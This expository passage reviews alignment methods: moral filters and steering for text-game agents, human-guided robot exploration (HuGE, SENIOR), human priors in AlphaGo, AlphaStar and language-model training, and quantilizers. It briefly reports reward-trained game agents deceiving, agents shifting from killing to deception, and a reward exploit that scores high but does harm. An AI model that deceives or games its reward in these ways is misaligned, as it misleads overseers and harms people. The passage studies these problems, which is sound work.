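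Steering works better against a single kind of violation. Agents steered away from deception at half strength scored 79 for deception, compared with 98 for the agent filtered during training and 142 for the one trained for points. Developers can also change the target or strength of steering without retraining the agent.

The trade-off may be milder for a stronger player. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), weaker models restrained Claude Sonnet 4.5 by penalising choices that they rated very differently from the safest option. In one game, avoidable violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. A stricter setting reduced them to 6.2% but cut the reward from 54.0 to 39.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also identified the violations, so these figures depend on its own moral judgment.

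### When a quest requires harm

In *Zork I*, the player breaks into a house, earns points for reaching the kitchen and steals what is inside. When Hendrycks and colleagues used the annotators' labels as the filter in this game, harm fell from 4.84 to 0.06 and completion fell from 5.32% to 2.57%. Results for single games are noisy, and completion rose in *Zork III* under the same filter. But Mujtaba and colleagues also found scenes in MACHIAVELLI where the player must commit a violation to progress.

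Blocking the burglary is a false block if finishing the quest justifies the burglary, and a correct block otherwise. The labels in Jiminy Cricket mark an act as harmful if it has a bad side, even when something else outweighs it, so they can't be used to decide which kind of block this is. The conflict between finishing the game and avoiding harm also varies from game to game. The expert walkthrough of the detective game *Deadline* has a harm score of 0, while the one for *Zork II* has a score of 37.6.

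Other false blocks are plain mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues set their threshold so that the moral model flagged 10% of harmless commands in a test. The classifiers in MACHIAVELLI make more of their mistakes in this direction because violations are rare. The one for killing catches 94.2% of killings (its recall, R) and has an F1 score, which combines recall and precision, of 0.203. Its precision, the share of flagged actions that really are killings, is therefore

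$$\frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.203 \times 0.942}{1.884 - 0.203} \approx 0.11$$

About eight in nine of its flags are false alarms. Mujtaba and colleagues consider this a minor risk because it makes the agent more cautious. But false alarms can also steer the agent away from a harmless action it needs to complete the quest.

### Harm in innocent-looking steps

In the circus game *Ballyhoo*, "go west" can take the player into a tent that is off limits. The annotators marked this as trespassing, but the moral model in Jiminy Cricket receives only "I go west." and cannot distinguish it from an ordinary walk. Harmful actions that the filter failed to block account for most of the remaining harm, since the harm score was 1.90 when the filter used the model and 0.13 when it used the annotators' labels.

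Delphi receives the last two descriptions of the scene along with each action, and this context helps. But a player could pick up poison, pour it into a glass and, many steps later, offer the glass to a guest. A filter that evaluates each command separately might allow all three, and step approval can have the same weakness. As Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, a penalty has an advantage here because it can account for the consequences.

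A filter can also replace one harm with another that is harder to notice. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and deception were negatively correlated among their steered agents, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in these games. Someone who checked only for deaths could therefore mistake a shift from killing to deception for an improvement.

### Whose morals the filter applies

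When two of the student annotators labelled the same 42 scenes, they agreed on every broad category and on 95% of the detailed labels. Ammanabrolu and colleagues also showed 210 scenes to 71 online workers, who agreed with the students on whether an action was good or bad 67% of the time and on the full label only 24% of the time. The students' agreement may therefore be largely due to their shared instructions. Most of the workers were white and politically liberal, so a different group might have disagreed in other ways. Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that the games, the labels and Delphi's training data all lean heavily towards Western norms.

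The choice of moral theory matters too. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a filter that blocks actions predicted to have unpleasant results instead of actions that people call wrong. Total harm rose from 1.90 to 2.44, but harm from the gravest acts, such as killing, fell from 0.054 to 0.040.

The same method can enforce almost any preference. In *Persona Dynamics* (2025), a personality classifier constrains the choices of agents playing the Jiminy Cricket games. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed their steering on agents that had trained with a moral filter, the deception score rose from 98 to 162.

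Another approach makes explicit whose judgments the agent learns from. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "moral shield" that removes actions the best available reasons do not support. For example, an agent on an errand should abandon it to save a drowning person. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the agent learns these reasons from a designated "moral judge", who tells it which obligation it should have followed. The agent then applies the correction in every situation with the same morally relevant facts, so a mistake by the judge would spread to all of them.

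## Human comparisons that direct a robot's exploration

The moral filters in text games steered agents away from certain actions. People can also steer an agent towards places worth exploring, which helps most when rewards are rare. For example, a robot that gets a reward only after opening three kitchen doors in the right order may never get one by moving at random.

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023) point out in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* that a reward both determines which behaviour is best and guides the search for that behaviour. Their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), uses human comparisons only to guide the search. The comparisons are much like those used to teach an agent to do a backflip, but HuGE never trains the robot to score well on them.

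### Choosing where to explore from

HuGE works on tasks whose goal is a state the robot can reach, such as a kitchen with three doors open. A person looks at two states the robot has already reached and picks the one closer to the goal, or answers "I don't know". A network called the goal selector learns from these answers to estimate the distance from each state s to the goal, written f(s). It fits the answers with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used to learn a reward from clips, with −f(s) in place of a clip's summed reward.

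HuGE then picks one of the visited states as the next place to explore from. Torne and colleagues call it a breadcrumb. The probability of picking s is

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{-\alpha f(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{-\alpha f(s')}}$$

where α determines how much HuGE trusts the goal selector. Suppose the robot has visited three states with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 3. With an α of 1, HuGE picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With an α of 3, it picks the first 95% of the time and the last only 0.2%. With an α of 0, it ignores the estimates and picks all three equally often.

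The robot uses its current policy to travel to the breadcrumb and then acts at random for a while. Any new state it reaches this way can become a later breadcrumb.

The policy learns by hindsight relabelling. Suppose the robot sets out to open a cabinet but opens the microwave instead. The attempt is a bad example of opening the cabinet but a perfectly good one of opening the microwave. HuGE therefore relabels each attempt with a state it did reach, g, and trains the policy to repeat the recorded actions when g is the goal:

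$$\max_\pi \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$$

The human answers do not appear in this formula. They affect only which attempts the policy has to learn from.

### What a wrong answer changes

If people rank the three states in the example in reverse order, HuGE with an α of 1 picks the state closest to the goal on about one trip in 11 instead of two in three. The robot wastes most of its trips, but what it learns on them is still correct, because each one shows a real way to get somewhere. With an α of 3, it would pick the closest state on only about one trip in 425, so trusting people more slows learning further when they are wrong, although it speeds learning up when they are right.

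If the same answers served as a reward, mistakes would change what the robot is trying to do. Torne and colleagues trained a goal selector on very noisy answers in a navigation task, and its estimates had three peaks, only one of them at the goal. An agent that maximises these estimates can settle on the wrong peak. Torne said in MIT News' *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* that an agent trained on the answers directly "would take the reward function too seriously". HuGE explores around all three peaks and learns how to reach each one.

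Torne and colleagues conclude that learning still converges to the optimal solution when feedback is wrong or absent. For this to hold, HuGE must keep some chance of picking every visited state, the robot must be able to return to the chosen state, and random actions from there must sometimes lead closer to the goal. Someone also has to specify the goal correctly, because the comparisons can't fix a mistake in it.

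In *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019), which describes the relabelling method HuGE builds on, the "optimal" policy is the one most likely to reach the goal, not the fastest, so the robot may learn a detour. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) adds that this kind of training ignores the fact that an attempt missed its original goal. Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, found that Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, outperformed plain imitation on relabelled attempts. Even with perfect guidance, then, HuGE's policies would probably still have room for improvement.

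### Results in simulation

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks. A program answered the comparisons using a hand-written measure of distance. The table shows the distance from the goal after training, averaged over four runs. The units differ between tasks.

| Task | HuGE | Comparisons used as a reward | Hand-written measure used as a reward | Relabelling without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
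| Four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Pushing a puck around walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Opening three kitchen doors | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 11.72 |
| Stacking three blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Building a castle from four blocks | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.87 |

By the end of training, HuGE succeeded about as often as a version that always explored from the best state. Using the comparisons as a reward did worse on every task. Wrong answers don't fully explain this, because agents trained on the hand-written measure, which has no labelling errors, did just as badly at stacking and building. Both of these alternatives used a different learning algorithm than HuGE, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of how the comparisons were used.

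Torne and colleagues tested bad feedback in the four-room task, where the agent starts about 1.6 units from the goal. They added random errors to the distances the program based its answers on. Larger errors slowed learning, but the agent still reached the goal, even with a noise level of 1. It also succeeded when the program answered only if one state was at least 0.5 units closer than the other, roughly the distance between neighbouring rooms. When the researchers stopped updating the goal selector partway through the rooms, the agent again took longer but reached the goal.

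The four rooms task is fairly easy even without human guidance. An agent that explored the least visited states ended up an average of 0.13 units from the goal, so bad guidance did not make HuGE's search hopeless, though it might in block stacking.

Shared mistakes also don't cancel out the way random errors tend to. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 55% and 60% of the human preferences in two robot-hand datasets contradicted the true reward. With comparisons like these, HuGE would probably explore in the wrong direction more often than it would with no guidance.

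Training on a learned reward can also be made more tolerant of wrong labels. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) reports that human labellers disagree roughly 25% of the time, and that earlier work found even 10% wrong labels can seriously harm training. *TREND* (2025) reports high success rates with up to 40% wrong labels, using a few expert demonstrations and three reward networks that filter out suspect labels for one another.

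### Crowds and physical robots

For the kitchen task, Torne and colleagues also collected 2,678 answers from 109 volunteers in 13 countries. Each volunteer saw about 30 pairs of images, which took less than two minutes. The robot learned better from the crowd than from the program, perhaps because people noticed progress that the hand-written measure missed. It also learned better from the crowd than from a group of four people, though the four gave only 1,670 answers.

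Two physical robot arms learned from far fewer comparisons. One learned to pick up socks and put them in place, with about 130 comparisons and 20 to 30 hours of training. The other learned to draw the letter U, with 150 comparisons and six hours of training. Both started with five imperfect demonstrations. MIT News says the crowd labelled these tasks, but Torne and colleagues describe a single annotator for each. In the drawing task, stray marks stay on the board and spoil the rest of the attempt, so the researchers kept HuGE's random exploration short.

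Both robots had a way to reset the scene after each attempt. Without one, HuGE tends to pick states that the robot can't reach from where it is, and the robot gets stuck. To avoid this, the method in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne and colleagues, 2023) first discards states that the robot's past experience suggests are out of reach, then uses human comparisons to guide the choice among the rest.

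With this method, a wheeled robot learned to cross a living room using 453 answers from 40 online workers over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl using 200 answers from 22 workers in an hour. Both robots started with about ten demonstrations. The bowl got stuck in a corner roughly every half hour, and a person nudged it out.

### A bonus for states people like and the robot rarely visits

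Another approach puts the guidance into the reward itself. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, train a robot on a reward learned from human comparisons of short clips and add a bonus for states that people like but the robot has rarely visited. The bonus depends on the ratio

$$g(s) = \frac{f_P(s)}{f_E(s)}$$

where f_P(s) is the density of states like s in the preference data and f_E(s) is their density in the robot's recent experience. SENIOR then rescales the ratios so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

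Here is an example with a robot that has to lock a door. The last column shows the bonus it would get for novelty alone, using 1/f_E and the same rescaling.

| Place | Preferred density | Visited density | Ratio | SENIOR bonus | Bonus for novelty alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the lock | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Starting position | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Far corner | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

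A robot that seeks only novelty goes to the corner, while one using SENIOR goes to the lock. If there is a better way to do the task in the corner, the robot using SENIOR is less likely to find it.

*Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that gives the robot a bonus where three learned reward models disagree. This sends the robot to places where people's wishes are still unclear, instead of places they are known to like. In the door-locking task, Ni and colleagues found that SENIOR concentrated on the area around the lock within 200,000 steps, while the earlier method did not.

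SENIOR also selects which clips people compare. It favors pairs in which the robot moves a lot and in clearly different directions, because these are easier to judge. On six simulated robot-arm tasks, the best version of SENIOR reached an average success rate of 97%, compared with 53% to 70% for five other methods. It came close to 100% on door locking with 250 comparisons, while the others needed at least 1,000. Removing either the bonus or the clip selection slowed learning. A program with access to the true reward answered all the comparisons, so these results don't show how well SENIOR works when people make mistakes.

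Ni and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 20 trials per task. SENIOR opened a door in 85% of trials and a box in 90%, while the other methods succeeded in 30% to 55% of trials on those tasks. It closed the box in 60% of trials, compared with 10% to 35% for the other methods.

### When a bonus is guidance and when it is a reward

The robot in SENIOR trains on the sum

$$r(s,a) + \beta_t\, b(s), \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0 (1-\rho)^t$$

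where r is the learned reward, b the rescaled bonus and ρ the rate at which the bonus fades. Ni and colleagues start β at 0.1.

While β is large, the bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Suppose finishing a task earns 1 point and ends the attempt, while hovering near the lock earns the full bonus of β points on each of 20 steps. When β is 0.1, hovering earns 2 points, more than finishing. Finishing becomes better once β drops below 0.05, which takes about 693 steps from 0.1 if ρ is 0.001. Hovering also makes the place more familiar, which lowers its bonus. The bonus acts as a reward early in training, but later it mainly affects behaviour through the experience it led the robot to collect, as in HuGE.

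In SENIOR, however, wrong answers still affect the robot after the bonus fades, because the remaining reward comes from the same people. When Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong in a test of their clip selection, performance fell sharply.

Other methods separate guidance from reward differently. In *SPEAR* (2026), a model that processes images and text writes a rough reward for approaching and touching the right object. Once the robot stops improving on this reward, *SPEAR* switches to one learned from comparisons. *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between improving the policy on the task reward and pulling it towards the eight attempts people liked best. In a grid world with a key, a door and a treasure, the agent never found the treasure without this pull. But the pull changes the policy directly,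 and the agent did best when none of the preferences were wrong.

Developers can also stop a bonus from changing the best policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) proves that this is possible for "potential-based" bonuses. Roughly, the agent gets a bonus for entering a favoured state and loses it on leaving, so it gains nothing by repeatedly entering and leaving. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) instead trains two policies. One explores with the bonus, and the other learns from the collected experience using only the task reward, so the bonus affects the second policy only by changing what experience it learns from.

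Separating exploration from learning can help even without human input. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) first explore with a search that trains no policy, then train a policy on the best routes. Their method explored about ten times more efficiently than standard novelty bonuses and set records on hard Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. Some of HuGE's advantage may therefore come from the separation rather than from the human answers.

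### What soft guidance leaves open

Soft guidance doesn't rule anything out, so it can't guarantee safety. If the most promising state is at the edge of a table, HuGE sends the robot there, then has it move at random. Balsells and colleagues warn that exploration in the real world can be catastrophic. Their wheeled robot had a separate system to avoid collisions. Robots can also combine guidance with human takeovers, which *OHP-RL* (2026) treats as another source of preferences.

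The comparisons also give little information about how the robot reached a state. A person who sees an open cabinet can't tell whether the robot opened it gently or wrenched the door, and relabelling trains the policy to repeat whichever it did. The person can only choose between two states, and can't report that something looks odd.

This still leaves the robot free to find movements nobody thought of, as long as the states along the way look promising. But a good strategy that first moves away from the goal is harder to find. In HuGE, with an α of 1, the robot picks a state that seems 10 units farther from the goal than the favourite once for every 22,000 times it picks the favourite. The sock-sorting robot trained for only about 10,000 steps, so it would almost certainly never explore from such a state.

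HuGE doesn't block actions, so it can't produce a log of stopped actions as a shield or a Blocker can. Developers can inspect the visited states that the goal selector ranks lowest, but not the states the robot never reached. In a simulator, they can also repeat training with α near 0 and see whether the robot finds a better route.

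## Human examples as a guide to search in Go, StarCraft and language models

The people who guided HuGE's robots compared two states and said which was closer to the goal. Recorded human behaviour guides an agent less directly. A database of Go games shows what players do, but it is only indirect evidence of what they prefer, because players make mistakes and overlook moves they would have preferred. Developers still use such records to decide where an agent should look first, and the effect on the agent's strength and originality has varied widely between tasks.

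### How AlphaGo's search used human games

A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no program can examine every continuation. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how AlphaGo chose which to examine. They trained a network on 30 million positions from games on an internet server until it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time. AlphaGo's search used the network's predictions as starting probabilities, or priors.

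The search runs many simulated continuations from the current position. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

where Q is the average result of the simulations that tried the move, P is the prior, N counts how often the search has tried the move, and c sets the amount of exploration. Early on, the second term dominates and the search follows human habits. The term shrinks each time the search tries a move, so results matter more later. At the end, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

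Suppose c is 5 and the favourite move has a prior of 50% and an average result of 0.05, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. An untried move starts with a Q of 0. If its prior is 1%, the search first tries it after about 60 simulations of the favourite. If its prior is 1 in 10,000, the search first tries it after about 18,700 simulations. But if the result of that first try is 0.2, the search tries the move again immediately, whatever its prior.

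In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, four games to one. In the second game it played move 37. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing that move at 1 in 10,000, and according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, this was AlphaGo's own estimate for a human player. AlphaGo's priors delayed the move in its search but didn't rule it out, which is probably how it came to play the move. Some earlier Go programs searched only the moves their networks rated as likely. If AlphaGo had excluded moves with a probability below 1 in 1,000, it could never have played move 37.

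Such a cut-off would also have excluded Lee's move 78, which helped him win the fourth game. Google DeepMind puts the probability of that move at 1 in 10,000 too. A model of what people usually do can give the best human moves a very low probability.

The search also needed a way to evaluate positions without relying on human habits. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to estimate who would win from each position, using 30 million positions from games that AlphaGo's networks played against themselves. When they trained it on human games instead, it mostly memorised the results. AlphaGo averaged this network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game, in which a small network that also imitated people chose the moves. Human games therefore influenced the evaluation too, but each simulated or self-played game was scored by who actually won.

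Silver and colleagues also improved a copy of the human-trained network through self-play. The copy won more than 80% of games against the original when neither used search, but AlphaGo played better when its search used priors from the original. They suggest that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one, so being less certain about what to do can make a network more useful for guiding exploration.

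### AlphaGo Zero learns without human games

In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random play and gave it only the rules. A single network supplied the priors and the estimates of who would win. After each game, training moved the priors towards the moves the search had favoured and the estimates towards the actual result, which made the next search stronger.

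After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. The new program also had a better network design, which accounted for a large part of the improvement, so the margin alone does not show how much harm the human examples did.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same network design and training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept some handcrafted features. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost 89–11 to a larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. Human examples did not stop Master from becoming far stronger than any person, though they may have limited it somewhat. The handcrafted features could also explain some of the gap between the two programs.

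Silver and colleagues then trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human games. The table compares the two networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play for three days | 49.0% | 0.177 |

The self-taught Go network was worse than the human-trained one at predicting professionals' moves, but better at predicting who would win their games. It also beat the human-trained network within its first 24 hours of training. So accuracy at predicting people's moves is a poor measure of strength, at least near the top. But the human-trained network was not trained further through self-play, so this comparison shows the limits of imitation, not that starting from human examples is harmful.

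AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including several standard corner sequences, and later favored variations that professionals had not known. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training.

The researchers also dropped a filter that every earlier program had used. It stopped a program from filling in its own "eyes", the enclosed spaces that keep a group of stones alive. AlphaGo Zero could make any legal move. To widen exploration further, the researchers mixed random noise η into the priors at the start of each search during self-play:

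$$P(a) = 0.75\,p_a + 0.25\,\eta_a$$

With 250 legal moves, a move that the network gives a probability of 0.01% ends up with an average prior of about 0.11%, roughly 11 times as high. The search can still reject the move if it leads to bad results.

### How human players changed

AlphaGo's unusual moves also affected how people played. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, another superhuman program, to compare the chances of winning after each move with the chances after the move KataGo rated best. They also recorded the point at which each game first differed from all earlier games in the data.

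The quality of play had changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before superhuman programs arrived, new moves scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points.

Memorisation of the programs' moves is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues looked only at the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice and found that these had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a position that nobody in the data had faced before.

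The timing alone can't prove that AI caused the improvement, but *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players, cites a natural experiment in Go that suggests it did. Players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) found much less disruption. Across 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024, AI had only a modest and short-lived effect on the distribution of opening moves, and the variety of openings has recently declined. Beheim mainly measured the first moves on the board, while Shin and colleagues looked for the first departure from any known sequence within 60 moves. The two findings are compatible, since players can agree more about how to begin and still depart from known sequences sooner.

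Human habits change, which complicates the use of human examples as a filter. *Hybrid social learning* reports that the moves of people and programs have become much more alike since 2017. A network trained on older games would probably give a low probability to some moves that professionals now play routinely.

### Why StarCraft needed human strategies

AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human data, but AlphaStar, a later program from DeepMind, depended on it. AlphaStar plays *StarCraft II*, in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) used human games in three ways.

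AlphaStar, a StarCraft II agent, first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%. During reinforcement learning, it was still penalised for KL divergence from this imitation policy. It also sometimes received extra reward for following a strategy taken from the human recordings, such as the first 20 buildings and units a player made.

To measure how much each use of human data helped, the researchers trained versions of the agent with progressively more of it. The ratings use the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

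| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| Same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| Same, with sampled human strategies as well | 1,540 |
| The game's "very easy" built-in opponent | 418 |
| The game's "elite" built-in opponent | 603 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. Starting from the imitation policy made it much stronger, but reinforcement learning then added only 84 points when nothing kept the agent near human play. A KL penalty that kept it closer to human play added another 380 points, enough to win about 90% of games against the version without the penalty.

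Vinyals and colleagues illustrate this with air units. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well on the ground. If it then builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so training discourages the attempt. Aircraft help only after thousands of well-chosen steps, which random exploration will almost never find. The human examples keep the agent trying such strategies until it is good enough to benefit from them.

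Exploration is harder in StarCraft than in Go partly because there are more options. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step and makes thousands of decisions per game, while a Go player has at most a few hundred possible moves each turn. The delay before the reward also matters, but it can't explain the difference alone, since AlphaGo Zero was also rewarded only at the end of each game. In Go, a beginner who captures a few more stones tends to win more games, so self-play can improve in small steps. AlphaGo Zero could also use the exact rules to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations before every move in training. AlphaStar had no such search and could not see everything its opponent was doing.

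The experiment used one map, one pairing of the game's three races and a limited amount of training. It shows that self-play alone failed badly at this scale, but doesn't prove that it would always fail.

Limiting how many actions AlphaStar could take in five seconds also helped. The researchers set the limit to keep matches fair, but removing it lowered AlphaStar's rating from 1,540 to 1,392. Halving it made almost no difference. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent perfects small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

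The full AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, compared with 84% for the version that only imitated people. This result qualifies the warning by Leike and colleagues that following human behaviour rarely leads to strongly superhuman performance. Human examples helped AlphaStar surpass most of the people it learned from because training also rewarded it for winning.

The human examples also suppressed some unusual behaviour. AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, and it could target places outside its view more precisely. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it did not seem to exploit these advantages, because it started from human examples. This restriction is useful in a fair contest, but it would leave useful abilities unused in a task where inhuman play is welcome.

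### Whether language models get beyond their starting point

A language model first learns to imitate human text. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems, for example. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training finds new solutions or only makes the model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

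The usual test is called pass@k. A model makes k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of passing is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a starting model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and a harder one in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 95% and the harder one in 0%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 47.5% and the starting model 26%. With 128 attempts per problem, the starting model has a 92% chance of solving the harder problem at least once, so it averages 96% and the trained model 50%.

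Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. Across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but their starting models overtook them when both were given many. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. They conclude that the training they tested improved existing abilities but narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. AlphaGo's self-play network had a similar weakness, since it played better than the network trained only on human games but was less useful for guiding search.

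One objection is that a model given many attempts can succeed by guessing. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition often used for these tests, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another language model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME problems even with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the reasoning by hand and found valid solutions from the starting models, so guessing probably explains only part of their result.

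Other researchers chose tasks that the starting model could hardly do. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many times it tried. It improved most on the tasks where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics problems that the starting model already handled well, the trained model did no better, or did worse, when both were allowed many attempts.

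Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) controlled more tightly for what the model already knew. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, they taught a model invented operations on strings of text, then rewarded it for solving problems that combined two of them. It became better at combining three or more, which it had not practised. Rewarding it for single operations did not have this effect. The model had learned a new way to combine skills, but the skills themselves came from earlier training.

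*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the sceptics' case more generally. The model learns from answers it produces during training, so an answer with zero probability can never earn a reward. In their experiments, the trained models could reach some new solutions but generally lost more than they gained.

Language models rarely give any answer a probability of exactly zero, so much of the dispute is about how unlikely an answer can be before training misses it. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a group of 16 attempts contains it 0.16% of the time, and a group of 512 contains it 5% of the time. The temporary masks in the chess experiments addressed the same problem by removing moves the model had already tried.

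Finding the answer is only half the problem if a KL penalty then holds the model near its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the policy that best balances reward and divergence is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, training can multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most e^(1/β). For an answer that starts at 1 in 10,000, a β of 0.2 allows a final probability of about 1.5%. Halving β to 0.1 allows about 69%.

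*ProRL* kept the penalty but occasionally replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained. This lets the model move further from the starting model while staying close to its current reference. In the example, one such replacement with β at 0.2 would again allow 69%, since the second round of training starts from 1.5%.

Yue and colleagues tested a small KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting model. Adding it left the model's success with one attempt about the same but greatly lowered its success with 128 attempts. Even without the penalty, the trained models did not overtake their starting models at large numbers of attempts. For AlphaStar, a KL penalty had preserved useful variety, so its effect on exploration evidently depends on the task and the rest of the training method.

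## Staying close to what a trusted person might do

AlphaStar's KL penalty kept it near human play so that it would not lose useful strategies. Developers can also keep an agent near human behaviour for safety. If a trusted person would almost never do something disastrous, an agent that behaves much like that person should almost never do it either. Several theorems make this reasoning exact. They differ in their assumptions about the person and in whether the agent can do better than the person.

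### Picking at random from a person's better options

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed not to maximize its score. It starts from a trusted distribution D, such as the plans a person might choose, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each one. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the top plans that together make up a share q of the probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to D. If q is 1, the agent imitates the person. As q approaches 0, the agent picks the highest-scoring plan that the person might conceivably choose.

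*New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates. It could do so by making some other fatal illness more common. People would find this plan bizarre, so a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, however well it scores.

Keeping a share q of the distribution and scaling it back up to 100% makes each surviving plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm done by plan a, and harm is never negative, then the quantilizer's expected harm is

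$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,E_D[c]$$

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a. If the person's expected harm is 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1. Nobody has to know which plans are the harmful ones.

The earlier example of three routes shows how the limit weakens as q shrinks. The routine route is worth 10 and the odd good route 14. The exploit scores 20 but is worth −50. Suppose the person takes these routes 97.9%, 2% and 0.1% of the time, in that order, and each use of the exploit counts as one unit of harm.

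| q | Limit on expected harm | Exploit taken | Average score | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1% | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 5% | 14.3 | 10.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% | 14.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100% | 20.0 | −50.0 |

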